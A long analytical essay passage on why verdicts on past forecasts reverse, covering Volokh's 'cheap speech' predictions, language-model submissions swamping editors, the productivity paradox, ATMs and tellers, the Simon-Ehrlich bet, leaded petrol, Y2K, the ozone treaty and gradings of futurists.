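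Benkler partly foresaw this. In the book, he warned that companies that owned the means of communication could make some sites easier to reach and sell that advantage, and that sites that couldn't pay would then lose out however good they were. His optimism therefore depended on the basic tools staying cheap, open and neutral. Anyone who blames him for the state of today's platforms should first decide whether that condition still holds.

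### Thirty years of verdicts on one forecast

Most writing about the early web is too vague to grade. Eugene Volokh's law review article *Cheap Speech and What It Will Do* (1995) is an exception. It made dozens of concrete forecasts about what would happen once distributing words, music and video cost almost nothing.

The article predicted that people would pick songs from a huge online library, and that software would suggest more by artists they might like. They would read books on a folding screen and assemble their own newspapers from several publishers. Columnists would no longer need a newspaper. In one of the article's calculations, a columnist with 30,000 subscribers, each paying about $7.50 a year, would keep half a cent per reader per day after paper and transmission costs, or $150 a day. Newspapers would lose a "vast amount" of income from classified advertisements, because a searchable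 database is a far better way to find a flat. Classifieds had supplied 40 percent of newspapers' advertising revenue in the late 1980s.

Volokh also considered overload, four years before Noam's paper, and agreed with part of the objection, writing that most of the new material "will be junk". But readers already faced more books than anyone could look through, and they managed with the help of reviewers, friends and familiar names. Volokh expected reviewers to become more important as publishers became less so. He also expected richer speakers to keep attracting more attention, but wealth to matter much less than before. Noam's real disagreement with Volokh was over wealth, which Noam expected to matter at least as much online as it had on television.

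In the article's section "A Possible Dark Side", Volokh asked what would happen when extremists could reach hundreds of thousands of supporters, falsehoods had audiences of millions, and people could skip serious news altogether. He thought listeners would inform themselves better than editors had informed them, but noted that many people in the symposium audience disagreed.

The election-law scholar Richard Hasen revisited Volokh's 1995 forecast in a 2018 article, whose abstract is on the Election Law Blog. He called Volokh "remarkably prescient" for foreseeing streaming services, tablets, the end of newspaper classifieds and the weakening of publishers. But he saw a "considerably darker" picture for American democracy than Volokh had. He argued that cheap speech had undermined newspapers and political parties, diluted trusted sources, and helped demagogues appeal directly to voters. He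 also expected the loss of local newspapers to increase corruption in state and local government.

Hasen says that most of the events Volokh predicted in 1995 had happened by 2018, so the predictions did not simply turn out wrong. The judgment of whether those events were good for democracy changed. Volokh had also not followed one consequence far enough. He presented the loss of classified advertising as a reason for newspapers to go electronic, while Hasen treats the loss of the newspapers themselves as a danger to honest government.

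Volokh's view has changed too, though less than Hasen's criticism suggests. A draft of *What Cheap Speech Has Done* (Volokh, 2018) describes people using the web to publish lies about former lovers and local businesses. These people often have too little money to be worth suing, so the threat of damages that had restrained newspapers does not restrain them. Volokh wrote that the old gatekeepers had shut out much that was good as well as much that was bad. In the published version (Volokh, 2021), he emphasized equality, arguing that ordinary people could reach large groups more easily than ever and that many complaints about the internet came from this.

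The 2021 article also corrected, in effect, a central forecast of 1995 that control would pass from intermediaries to speakers and listeners. *The Return to Intermediary Control*, an extract in The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that control had returned to intermediaries in a new form. Facebook removed only a tiny fraction of what people posted, whereas a newspaper editor had rejected everything that didn't fit on the page. But the people running Facebook, Google and Twitter held a large share of the control that remained, which made it "more oligarchical than ever". The forecast was right that record labels and newspapers would lose control, but wrong if it meant that nobody would take their place.

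Hasen (2022), in *What If Nothing Is Enough to Save Us*, quotes Volokh as agreeing that disinformation in American elections is "a tremendously serious problem". The two scholars still disagreed about the law, for example over whether a state may forbid platforms from banning political candidates.

In 2025 Volokh began reprinting the original article in a Volokh Conspiracy series, *Setting the Wayback Machine to 1995*, so that readers could see what it had got right and wrong. The introduction, which also ran in Reason, gives two examples of mistakes: the word "infobahn" and the idea that people would print out their daily newsletters. Both are harmless errors that don't affect anyone's opinion of cheap speech. In the instalment on democratization, he reprints the 1995 text and leaves readers to judge it. His more serious self-criticism is in the 2021 article.

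### Judging the claims one at a time

The claim that nobody would get a hearing is false. Davis's boycott disproves it, as does any blogger who found an audience without a publisher. It is true that most people who publish will have hardly any readers. But that was also true of people who wrote to newspapers, and Volokh had said in 1995 that being able to publish to the whole world does not mean that the world will listen.

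The claim that attention would concentrate on a few has held up much better. The studies of links supported it from 1999 onwards, and the political scientist Matthew Hindman argued for it in *The Myth of Digital Democracy* (2009). But concentration doesn't show that the web is as closed as television was. It measures how unequal audiences are at a given time, not how easily a newcomer can join the top group or whether the people at the top repeat what they read lower down. Benkler's case depends on those two questions, and Noam's depends on whether money buys a place at the top, which a count of links can't settle either.

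The evidence on fragmentation is mixed. Benkler cites a study of political blogs in which about 15 percent of the links from the most prominent ones went to the other side. If bloggers had linked without regard to politics, and the two sides had been equal in number, the figure would have been about 50 percent. So bloggers strongly favored their own side but still linked to the other. Some of those links were presumably meant to mock, which is still a kind of contact, though not the kind Sunstein wanted. The later studies of search results, which found little sign of filter bubbles, also count against the strongest version of the fear.

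The pessimists' case is strongest on paid reporting. Hasen describes the demise of local newspapers as a fact, and *Reviving the Press Clause*, a recent essay in the Columbia Law Review, calls the threats to newspapers' economic viability "unmistakable". According to Benkler, the legal scholar Neil Netanel had already worried that volunteers could not replace large, well-funded news organisations in holding governments and companies to account.

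However, the Babel objection did not predict this harm. Newspapers lost classified advertising because a database can list, in Volokh's example, every one-bedroom flat under $850 within three miles of a university. That would have happened even if no amateur had ever published an opinion. Critics can fairly count the decline of newspapers against the internet, but not as evidence that too many voices drown one another out.

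The decline also makes Benkler's comparison less favourable to open publishing than it looked in 2006. He compared the mass media alone with the mass media plus a layer of amateurs who checked and corrected them. If the web also took away the income that paid for reporting, the mass media in the second case produce less of it, and the amateurs have fewer facts to work with. Whether the gain in speakers outweighs the loss of reporters is partly a matter of values, which may be why Volokh and Hasen could agree about so many events and still give different verdicts. *How Cheap Speech Underserves and Overheats Democracy*, an essay published alongside Volokh's in 2021, says both that people can communicate and collaborate with unprecedented ease and that cheap speech has in important ways "failed democracy".

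### What Wikipedia shows about junk

The remaining claim is that junk would crowd out good work. The best evidence against it is Wikipedia, which lets anybody change most of its articles, usually without giving a name. If open publishing inevitably led to babble, Wikipedia should have filled up with advertising, insults and mistakes within a few years of its launch in 2001. Instead it became one of the most widely used reference works in the world, which is powerful evidence against the strong form of the fear.

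Wikipedia is weaker evidence about open publishing in general, because it is unusual. Benkler noted that sites built for very large groups need rules and reputation systems to prevent chaos, and that a wiki also has a single shared text. People with different views of a subject have to fit them into the same article, where they "must jostle for space".

On Wikipedia a correction replaces the error, whereas on a social network both can stay up forever and the false post may travel further. A Wikipedia editor can also restore the previous version of an article with a few clicks, often in less time than the vandal took to spoil it. Wikipedia thus brought back the scarcity of space that the web had abolished, and made damage easier to repair than to cause. It shows that an open system can keep junk out under those conditions, but it isn't a precedent for sites that lack them.

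### When writing became cheap as well

Volokh's forecasts were about the cost of distributing speech. *Cheap Speech Creation* (Chen, 2021) separates this from the cost of creating speech, which had also fallen as easy-to-use tools let more people create it. Chen wrote before language models became widely available. Since about 2023, anybody has been able to get pages of fluent prose or plausible code in a few seconds.

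This matters because the effort of writing used to limit how much people submitted. In 1995 anyone could in principle send a journal a hundred articles, but they would have had to write them first, so editors never had to plan for people who could produce that many in a morning. The most exposed venues are those that commit to looking at everything they receive, such as journals, research paper archives, and software projects that invite bug reports from the public.

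Suppose a journal receives 100 manuscripts a month, of which 20 are good. Its editor needs an hour to judge each one and has 120 hours a month, which is enough to read them all. Then 400 machine-written manuscripts a month start to arrive as well, all poor but none obviously so. The editor can now read only 120 of the 500. If they come in random order, the editor will find about 5 of the 20 good ones, even though the good authors are writing as well as before.

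Suppose the editor learns to spot nine in ten of the machine-written manuscripts in five minutes each, without rejecting any human author by mistake. Checking all 500 takes about 42 hours. That leaves 78 hours for the 140 manuscripts that remain, which is enough to read a little over half of them and find about 11 of the good ones. The check more than doubles the number of good papers found, but the journal is still much worse off than before the machine-written manuscripts arrived.

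The editor could also charge a fee, limit each author to two submissions a year, or accept work only from people with a known record. Any of these might make the total manageable again. But fees are hardest on people without money, and requiring a known record is hardest on newcomers, the people open publishing was supposed to help.

Email is a precedent for this kind of overload. In 2006 Benkler observed that spam and the volume of messages had already made mass email a poor way to get people's attention. But people kept using email with those they knew and on mailing lists they had chosen to join.

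Machine-written text also threatens the filter that Benkler relied on. A link was informative because somebody had read a page and thought it worth recommending. If software writes both the pages and the recommendations, the number of links is much weaker evidence of what people think. In 1999, Noam described a similar problem with email campaigns that "substitute technology and organization for people" and so manufacture the appearance of public opinion. Noam argued that as messages to officials multiplied, the officials would have no additional time to read them, and the people who could get a message through would become more powerful. Much the same argument applies to journal editors.

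There are reasons not to assume the worst. Some machine-written work is good, and an editor who rejects all of it will miss that work. Language models can also read, so checking may become faster, as writing has. In the example above, a program that did the five-minute check would save the editor 42 hours, enough to find about 17 of the 20 good papers. Much depends on whether it is easier to write something that looks sound or to find out that it isn't, which probably varies by subject. For example, a program can test code by running it, but it can't test a history essay that way.

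A limit on submissions is also ambiguous evidence. It shows that editors thought they had a problem, but the limit may solve it. A rise in submissions does not prove that good work is getting lost, since the extra ones may be easy to reject. Better evidence would be a fall in the share of good work that gets read, longer waits for a decision, or fewer acceptances for first-time authors, compared with similar venues that had no such rise.

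If such evidence does accumulate, the outcome will be much the same as the critics of 1999 predicted, with good work lost among bad, but the cause will be different. People will still be tempted to say the critics were right after all. The Babel objection was that opening publication to everyone would cause this loss, and for some twenty years after publication opened, filters coped better than the strongest form of the objection allowed. Nothing that machines write now can change the verdict on those years. Nor would the evidence support Sunstein's argument, which was about a fragmented public rather than overwhelmed editors.

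Noam deserves more credit, because his argument did not depend on who or what produced the messages. He held that attention stays scarce when messages become cheap, so the price of getting attention rises. That applies to language models as easily as to email. But he did not say when the price would rise or by how much, and a prediction that attention will always be scarce can hardly fail.

We can separate the two causes by looking at venues whose rules have not changed. If a journal has taken free submissions by email since at least 2015, coped for years, and was overwhelmed only after language models arrived, openness alone cannot explain the problem. But the old fear deserves more credit than it usually gets if newly open venues were already overwhelmed before 2023.

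## What makes verdicts reverse?

A second technology can reverse the verdict on a first. Something similar happened with cash machines and bank tellers, and language models may yet change people's minds about open publishing. Verdicts on other old predictions reversed because the effects came late, because the result depended heavily on the year people checked, because companies controlled the research, or because people acted on a warning.

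People can also use each of these causes as an excuse. An optimist whose prediction has failed can say that the benefits are still coming, and a pessimist can say that the warning prevented the harm. These claims are sometimes true, so it helps to know what evidence each cause would leave.

### Computers and the productivity statistics

The economist Robert Solow (1987) wrote in *We'd better watch out*, a New York Times book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour of work had grown by 3.4 percent a year between 1948 and 1973, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*. Between 1979 and 1997, as computers spread through offices, it grew by 1.2 percent a year. Output per hour doubles in about 21 years at the earlier rate and about 58 years at the later one.

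Productivity growth then rose from about 1.5 percent a year in 1974–1994 to 2.8 percent in 1995–2004, according to the economist Chad Syverson, whose figures cover slightly different years. Many economists credited computers, and Solow's doubts began to look premature. The doubts returned when growth fell back to 1.3 percent a year in 2005–2015, even though firms had far more computing power than in 1995.

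*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains how a useful technology can make productivity look worse before it looks better. A firm that buys computers also has to redesign its procedures, train its staff and adapt its software. This work takes paid time, but its results don't appear on a balance sheet and are mostly absent from national statistics.

Suppose a wholesaler has 100 clerks who process 1,000 orders a day. It buys computers and takes ten clerks off orders for two years to work out a better system and teach it to the others. The wholesaler still pays 100 people but processes only 900 orders a day, so its measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The ten clerks are producing something valuable, but the statistics don't count it. In the third year they return to processing orders, and with the new system the 100 clerks process 1,200 a day. Measured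 productivity rises by a third, which overstates the improvement because the firm is drawing on two years of uncounted work.

The error in measured productivity growth is negative at first and positive later, tracing a rough J on a graph. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think this happens with any technology that changes how most firms work. Factory owners gained little from electricity for a generation because they first had to redesign their buildings' layout. In the British industrial revolution, wages stagnated for about half a century while industry grew.

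Hidden investment explains part of Solow's puzzle. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added it to the American figures, productivity (here, output relative to all inputs, including machines) was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. The official statistics had therefore missed a good deal of growth, most of it connected with software.

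But the adjustment doesn't do much to explain the slowdown after 2004. The gap widened by about 4 percent between 2004 and 2017, or 0.3 percentage points a year, while growth in output per hour had dropped by 1.5 points. These are different measures of productivity, but the mismatch is large. Hidden investment could also explain part of the slowdown only if it distorted the figures more after 2004 than before. The gap was still widening in 2017, thirty years after Solow's remark, so the official figures were still too low overall, and the overestimate that should follow had not yet appeared in the totals.

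A delay that long is hard to distinguish from an effect that was smaller than people hoped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge the rival view that the promise of recent technology is unfounded. For the original puzzle, *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviews the argument that computers were not "everywhere" in the sense that matters, since they made up a fairly small share of the country's capital. We shouldn't expect such a small share to have transformed economy-wide figures.

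Somebody who defended computers in 1990 by saying "give it time" could have been asked to show that firms were spending heavily on reorganisation and that those that had finished were already doing better than the rest. Issues in Science and Technology notes that detailed studies did find effects of computers that did not show up in the economy-wide numbers. Those findings made patience reasonable, which the novelty of computers alone did not. An evaluation can also come too late. For example, switching off the algorithm for X's feed revealed nothing about what switching it on had done.

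### Cash machines, then phones

MX, a company that sells software to banks, says that in 1973 the New York Times reported a forecast that cash machines would replace up to 75 percent of bank tellers. Instead, the number of tellers in the United States rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to the University of Michigan.

The economist James Bessen explained why cash machines had done so little damage to teller jobs. The Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox* quotes him as saying that an average city branch needed about 21 tellers before cash machines and about 13 with them. That made a branch cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. In *Toil and Technology*, Bessen (2015) concluded more broadly that new technology moves workers into new jobs more than it replaces them.

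The story became popular with economists, partly because they could use it to correct politicians. In 2011 President Obama had cited cash machines as an example of how businesses manage with fewer workers. The Conversable Economist (2015) countered with Bessen's data, which showed that the number of tellers had held steady or risen slightly as the machines spread.

The figures support a weaker claim than the one people usually took from them. Between 1988 and 2004, tellers per branch fell by more than a third while the number of city branches rose by more than 40 percent, according to a passage quoted in Hacker News' *ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*. Suppose a bank starts with 100 city branches and 21 tellers in each, or 2,100 tellers, and ends up with 140 branches and 13 tellers in each, or 1,820. The new branches have saved most of the jobs that the machines would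 otherwise have eliminated, but the bank still employs 13 percent fewer tellers. Much of the national increase since 1970 must therefore have come from somewhere else, probably from the years before 1988, when banks had far fewer machines. Deregulation also encouraged banks to open branches, so lower running costs don't explain all the jobs saved.

By the time Bessen's article came out, the number of tellers was already falling. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 350,000 in 2023 and expected the decline to continue. In March 2026 the writer David Oks published the essay that the Hacker News discussion was about. In its title, he attributes the loss of teller jobs to the iPhone rather than the cash machine.

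A cash machine does one of a teller's tasks, usually at the branch, while a banking app lets customers avoid the branch altogether. Cheaper branches protected tellers' jobs only as long as customers wanted branches. If cash machines had eventually replaced tellers, banks would have kept their branches and employed fewer tellers in each. Instead, American banks have closed more branches than they have opened since about 2010, which fits the spread of banking apps better. The closures also fit the financial crisis and a wave of mergers, so apps are probably not the only cause.

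None of this vindicates the 1973 forecast, which named a particular machine and was badly wrong for more than thirty years. A much vaguer claim, that technology would eventually do away with most tellers, looks more accurate every year. The reassuring lesson that people took from Bessen's data has also held up poorly, because it treated a result about one machine as a rule about machines in general. Commentators still use it. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, described AI and jobs as "still in an ATM phase", although that phase has ended for tellers.

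### A bet on five metals

The biologist Paul Ehrlich believed a growing population would run short of raw materials. The economist Julian Simon believed people would respond to high prices by using less, finding more, recycling and inventing substitutes, so that materials would become cheaper in the long run. Simon offered to bet on any raw material over any period longer than a year. On 6 October 1980, Ehrlich and two colleagues accepted and chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten.

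They put an imaginary $1,000 into the five metals. If their inflation-adjusted price rose over the next ten years, Simon would pay the difference, and if it fell, Ehrlich would. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, according to HumanProgress, a website that argues that living standards are improving. Under the terms of the bet, that payment meant the metals had lost about 58 percent of their real value.

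Ehrlich lost the bet regardless of what prices did later, but how much his loss tells us about scarcity is an open question. Many textbooks and columnists treated it as close to proof that resources were not running out.

*Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) re-ran the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of the 99 bets, with an average return of 12.8 percent. 1980 to 1990 was among the 15 worst decades for him, and 1998 to 2008 was the best. He would have won 59.5 percent of the bets over 25-year periods.

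The winner depends heavily on the start year. Simon would have won eight of the ten bets that began in the 1980s, and Ehrlich six of the ten that began in the 1990s, according to Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010). The average return is just as sensitive to the years included. An earlier version of the study by Kiel and colleagues stopped in 2007, with 98 bets instead of 99, and gave Ehrlich an average return of 10.5 percent. The extra bet must have returned well over 200 percent to raise the average to the later version's figure, unless the researchers also revised some of the older prices.

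The ninety-nine bets are weaker evidence than they seem because they overlap. The bets for 1980–1990 and 1981–1991 share nine years, so one boom in metal prices gives Ehrlich a run of wins. The data contain only about ten separate decades, so his 61.6 percent win rate is compatible with a coin toss. It is no better as proof of scarcity than his loss in the original bet was as proof of plenty.

Analysts can also change the winner without changing the dates. When HumanProgress compared metal prices with the hourly pay of American blue-collar workers instead of with other prices, Simon won 54.2 percent of the decades up to 2019. The bet also had a clause that cancelled it if the United States was at war on one day in September 1990. HumanProgress extended this clause to remove all the war years, and Simon won 69.9 percent of the 73 remaining bets. Comparing prices with pay is a sensible way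 to measure whether people can afford metal, but the two men bet on metal prices relative to other prices. Removing the war years is harder to defend, because the men had agreed on a single date and wars tend to push metal prices up.

Looking at a longer period supports Simon's position more than any of these adjustments. Econlib summarises work by the data scientist Hannah Ritchie, who found that real prices of the five metals were not much different in 2022 from 1900. Over that time, annual production grew 40-fold for copper and 250-fold for nickel. If those metals had been close to running out, such growth should have made them much more expensive.

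Suppose you think real metal prices would rise in 65 percent of decades if resources were getting scarcer and in 45 percent if they weren't. A fall then has a probability of 35 percent if resources are getting scarcer and 55 percent if they aren't, a likelihood ratio of about 0.64. If you had started with a credence of 0.5 in growing scarcity, Ehrlich's loss in 1990 should have reduced it to about 0.39, which is a real change but far from the refutation that the columnists described.

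This kind of reversal is recognisable because the verdict swings back and forth as the window moves. When an effect is merely late, waiting longer should move the verdict in one direction. Here the verdict swings because booms, recessions and cartels affect ten-year prices more than scarcity does.

### Leaded petrol

General Motors began selling tetraethyl lead in February 1923 as a petrol additive that stops car engines from knocking. Scientists at Harvard, Yale and elsewhere had warned the company beforehand (Kovarik 2005, *Ethyl*). When the US Public Health Service asked whether the additive might be a "serious menace to public health", Thomas Midgley, who ran the research, replied that GM had considered the matter very seriously but had no experimental data.

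In October 1924 workers making the additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and became violent, and five died. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol. Within days the US Bureau of Mines published a study of animals that had breathed exhaust fumes. In it, the bureau called the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote". GM had paid for the study under a contract that let the company control the results and the timing of their release. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and an expert on industrial poisons, pointed out that the bureau had ventilated the cages well and had not let lead dust accumulate.

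The Public Health Service then appointed a committee of medical experts, which had about seven months to investigate. Its investigators examined 252 men in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers with and without exposure to leaded petrol, and factory workers who handled lead. Drivers who had used leaded petrol for about two years showed no definite signs of absorbing lead. But 15 percent of garage workers who handled leaded petrol had high levels of lead in their faeces, compared with 6 percent in garages that didn't use it and over 80 percent of the factory workers.

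In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that states regulated it. It also said that it had studied few people for a short time, that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and that the government must continue the investigation. The committee read the available evidence carefully, but that evidence covered adult men for two years and could not show what twenty years of leaded petrol would do to children.

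The government did not continue the investigation, and for the next fifty years industry paid for almost all research on lead (Needleman 1998, *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*). Most of the money went to Robert Kehoe, who directed a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. From 1925 to 1958 he was also medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive (*Round and Round It Goes*).

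Kehoe argued that lead was a natural part of the human body and harmless below a certain level. As evidence, he reported finding it in people he considered unexposed. But one such group worked at a plant that used the additive, and although they did not handle it, they breathed the same air as those who did. When critics objected, he went to a Mexican village, found lead there too, and took this as confirmation, but the villagers were eating from pottery that contained lead. If everyone in a comparison has absorbed lead, the exposed group will not look unusual.

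The geochemist Clair Patterson came across the error while measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the earth. Lead from the air kept contaminating his samples, so he built an extremely clean laboratory, then measured preindustrial material such as ancient ice and mummies. In 1965 he argued that the lead levels Kehoe called normal were only typical. According to Needleman, Patterson's results showed that modern people carried about 100 times as much lead as their distant ancestors. Patterson lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

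Carmakers began producing cars for unleaded petrol in the 1970s, and leaded petrol was off the American market by 1986. National health surveys found that the average American's blood contained 12.8 micrograms of lead per decilitre in 1976–1980 and 2.8 in 1988–1991. Part of the fall occurred because food companies also stopped soldering cans with lead in those years. Needleman's research on children had helped bring about the phase-out, so he was not a neutral historian of the dispute. But the blood surveys don't depend on his account, and they are hard to reconcile with Kehoe's claim that the lead came from nature.

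This was partly another slow effect, since the committee had said that two years might be too short. But the verdict lasted four decades because the people who could afford to check it had a reason not to. Patterson's comparison required great care and a clean room, but nobody had to wait forty years for lead to build up before making it.

Company money doesn't by itself make a finding wrong. Meta, for example, helped with the 2020 election studies but didn't have the control over publication that GM had secured in its contract. Anyone who suspects that somebody controlled the evidence should check whether the contract had terms like GM's, whether studies that would have been easy to do are missing, and above all whether people without a stake get a different answer when they repeat the work.

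### Warnings that people act on

A prediction is self-defeating when it fails because people believed it. The sociologist Robert Merton observed in 1936 that a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes. His example was Karl Marx's forecast that workers would grow poorer as wealth became concentrated in fewer hands. Merton suggested that socialists who spread the idea had encouraged workers to organise, and that organised workers had then slowed the process.

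When people heed a warning and prevent the harm, the warning afterwards looks just like a false alarm, as with the van drivers who kept their jobs. Hindsight bias also makes the danger seem smaller than it did beforehand. To tell a successful warning from a false alarm, researchers can look for places that ignored the warning, or model a world in which everyone ignored it.

#### The year 2000 bug

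Many old computer programs stored years as two digits. A program that calculated interest from 1998 to 2000 might subtract 98 from 00 and get minus 98 years. In the late 1990s, experts warned that such errors could disrupt banks, power grids and hospitals. Governments and companies spent about $300 billion on preparations, according to The Conversation, though other estimates run as high as $500 billion. When 2000 began, there were only minor problems.

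January 2000 passed with few serious computer failures. The programmers who had done the Y2K work thought it had succeeded, but Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, concluded that most of the spending had been unproductive or at least misdirected.

The best evidence for Quiggin's view comes from places that did little to prepare. Quiggin recounts in *Y2K* that before January 1, 2000, governments issued travel warnings for countries such as Italy and Russia, and some embassies sent staff home. Those countries came through about as well as the United States and Britain. The people who had run the repairs noticed this too. Maggie Parent, a Morgan Stanley representative, had expected "significant blowouts" and said the question of why there were none was "plaguing all of us", according to a news report reposted by the Cult Education Institute.

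Defenders of the repairs replied that the comparison was unfair. Less prepared countries relied less on computers and were more used to coping when things broke, according to The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000). Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald that Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's readiness commission, made the same objection when the research firm IDC said that exaggerating the bug had cost $70 billion worldwide. *A Y2K Point of View on Economic and Cultural Developments* also found that the United States and Russia had the same outcome for different reasons.

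This is a good reply about Russia and a weaker one about Italy, a rich country with plenty of computers. It doesn't work at all for comparisons within one country, because, as Quiggin points out, some schools and businesses had done little or nothing although they used much the same machines as their neighbours. He adds that people could have checked for early failures. The consulting firm Gartner had expected about 30 percent of failures to occur before 2000, because many programs handle future dates. If that was right, organisations that had ignored the problem should have had serious trouble in 1999, but they didn't.

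But organizations that hadn't prepared also benefited from other people's work. An Italian firm that bought an updated program in 1999 got corrections that American customers had demanded and paid for, so the comparison makes the repairs look less useful than they were. It also provides little evidence about the systems that mattered most, because nearly all the big banks and power companies in the countries that depended on such systems had done the work. A school can fix its timetable by hand, but that doesn't show how a bank would cope if it couldn't calculate its customers' balances.

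The Y2K bug was real, and the forecasts of widespread collapse in unprepared countries were wrong. It is still unclear how much of the money was wasted. Even critics of the spending disagree widely. IDC estimated the waste at $70 billion, less than a quarter of the usual estimate of total spending, while Quiggin thinks most of the spending did little good.

#### The ozone layer

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. CFCs are so stable that they last long enough to drift up to it, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it in another reaction. The chlorine atom can repeat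 this process and destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. Two years later governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them to halve production of the main CFCs. Later amendments banned almost all production. The predicted rise in ultraviolet light over most of the inhabited world did not happen, and scientists now expect ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around the 2060s.

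Researchers have had to model the world without the treaty, because comparing countries wouldn't show its effect. All countries share one atmosphere, so a country that ignored the treaty would still have been protected by the others' restraint. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues simulated an atmosphere in which production of ozone-destroying chemicals kept growing by 3 percent a year. In the simulation, the world lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065, compared with 1980. The ultraviolet light that burns skin more than doubled by 2060 during summer in the northern mid-latitudes.

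The weak point is the assumed growth rate of 3 percent a year, which increases production tenfold in 78 years. Companies might well have found substitutes before then. The figure for 2065 is an estimate of what unrestrained use would have done, and is less reliable as a forecast of how much ozone loss people would have tolerated. Shorter simulations avoid most of this problem. Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues estimated in 2015 that without the treaty, the Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40 percent larger by 2013, and a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in 2011.

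This model of an imaginary world is more trustworthy than the control group Tetlock's experts invented for the Soviet Union, because its parts can fail tests in the real world. Chemists measured the reactions in laboratories. Aircraft flew into the ozone hole in 1987 and found that where a chlorine compound rose, ozone fell. The same kind of model, given the CFCs that people actually released, has to reproduce the ozone levels that instruments recorded. After the treaty, chlorine in the atmosphere peaked and began to decline, and the loss of ozone levelled off.

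Nothing comparable was possible with the year 2000 bug. Chlorine behaves the same way everywhere, but the bug was a huge number of different mistakes in different programs. A programmer who corrected one seldom learned what it would have done, and the correction removed the evidence. Scientists had watched the ozone layer thin before governments took serious action, and could then watch the damage slow. Most of the harm from the bug was due around a single date, and the important systems had been repaired by then.

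That is why a few doubts about growth rates have not reopened the verdict on CFCs, while people still argue about the Y2K bug. Comparing prepared and unprepared countries was a more direct test of the Y2K warnings, but it is useful only if those countries faced a similar danger.

### What each cause should leave behind

Anyone who defends a prediction by citing one of these causes should have evidence that the cause contributed to the outcome. Without that evidence, "give it time" and "we prevented it" are excuses. The table also lists findings that would count against each explanation, because a defence that no finding could weaken is no better than the vaguest prediction.

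| Cause | Evidence that it is at work | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The effects lag | People are making the costly changes that the effect depends on, and those who finished first already show it | Those who finished years ago show nothing |
| The technology or its rivals change | The trend turns as the new technology spreads, and in the way that technology would cause, such as branches closing | The trend turned before the new technology arrived |
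| The end date is arbitrary | The verdict swings back and forth when analysts move the start and end dates | Almost every choice of dates gives the same verdict |
| Interested parties control the evidence | They could block or delay results, obvious studies are missing, and independent researchers get a different answer | Independent researchers with full access get the same answer |
| People act on the warning | The action was early and large enough to matter, and harm occurred where people did nothing or appears in a model that has passed real tests | Places that faced the same danger did nothing and came to no harm |

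## How much depends on who grades a prediction, and which predictions are remembered?

Most of the causes in the table above take years to reverse a verdict. But two people can disagree about the same prediction on the same day because they grade differently. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky concluded that the record of past futurists was fine, while the programmer Dan Luu concluded that it was dreadful.

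### Two gradings of futurists

Karnofsky argues that advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history, and sceptics often reply that nobody can say anything useful about the distant future. So for *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Karnofsky asked the firm Arb Research to grade predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions.

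Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction. It marked each prediction right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Karnofsky looked at the predictions that reached at least 30 years ahead and left the ambiguous ones out of the percentages. The last two columns below show the results under other rules.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Score without the ambiguous | Score with half credit | Score with no credit |
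|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 45% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 34% | 28% |

Arb also rated how hard each prediction was, from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Among predictions rated 4 or 5 and marked right or wrong, Clarke got 14 of 24 right, Asimov 10 of 21 and Heinlein 1 of 17. Karnofsky found Asimov impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein unserious.

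Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 4 of 59 right, or 7 percent. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 percent and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10 percent. Several others had made predictions that were too vague or too far in the future to grade. Luu counted a near miss as a miss and didn't grade statements that something "may" happen, since they can't turn out false.

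Kurzweil is the only person on both lists, so the two conclusions differ partly because the graders looked at different people. Luu would have marked Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein lower than Arb did, but still thought they had done much better than the futurists on Wikipedia's list. *dan luu on futurist predictions*, a reply from September 2022, also attributes some of the disagreement to method, and favors evaluating track records "pretty differently" from Luu.

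In his predictions for 2019, Asimov wrote that the consequences of waste and pollution would "become more apparent and unbearable with time". Arb marked this right. Luu would not have graded it, because Asimov predicted only that an existing trend would continue. If a grader excluded five predictions like this one, all marked right, Asimov's score would fall from 44 to 38 percent.

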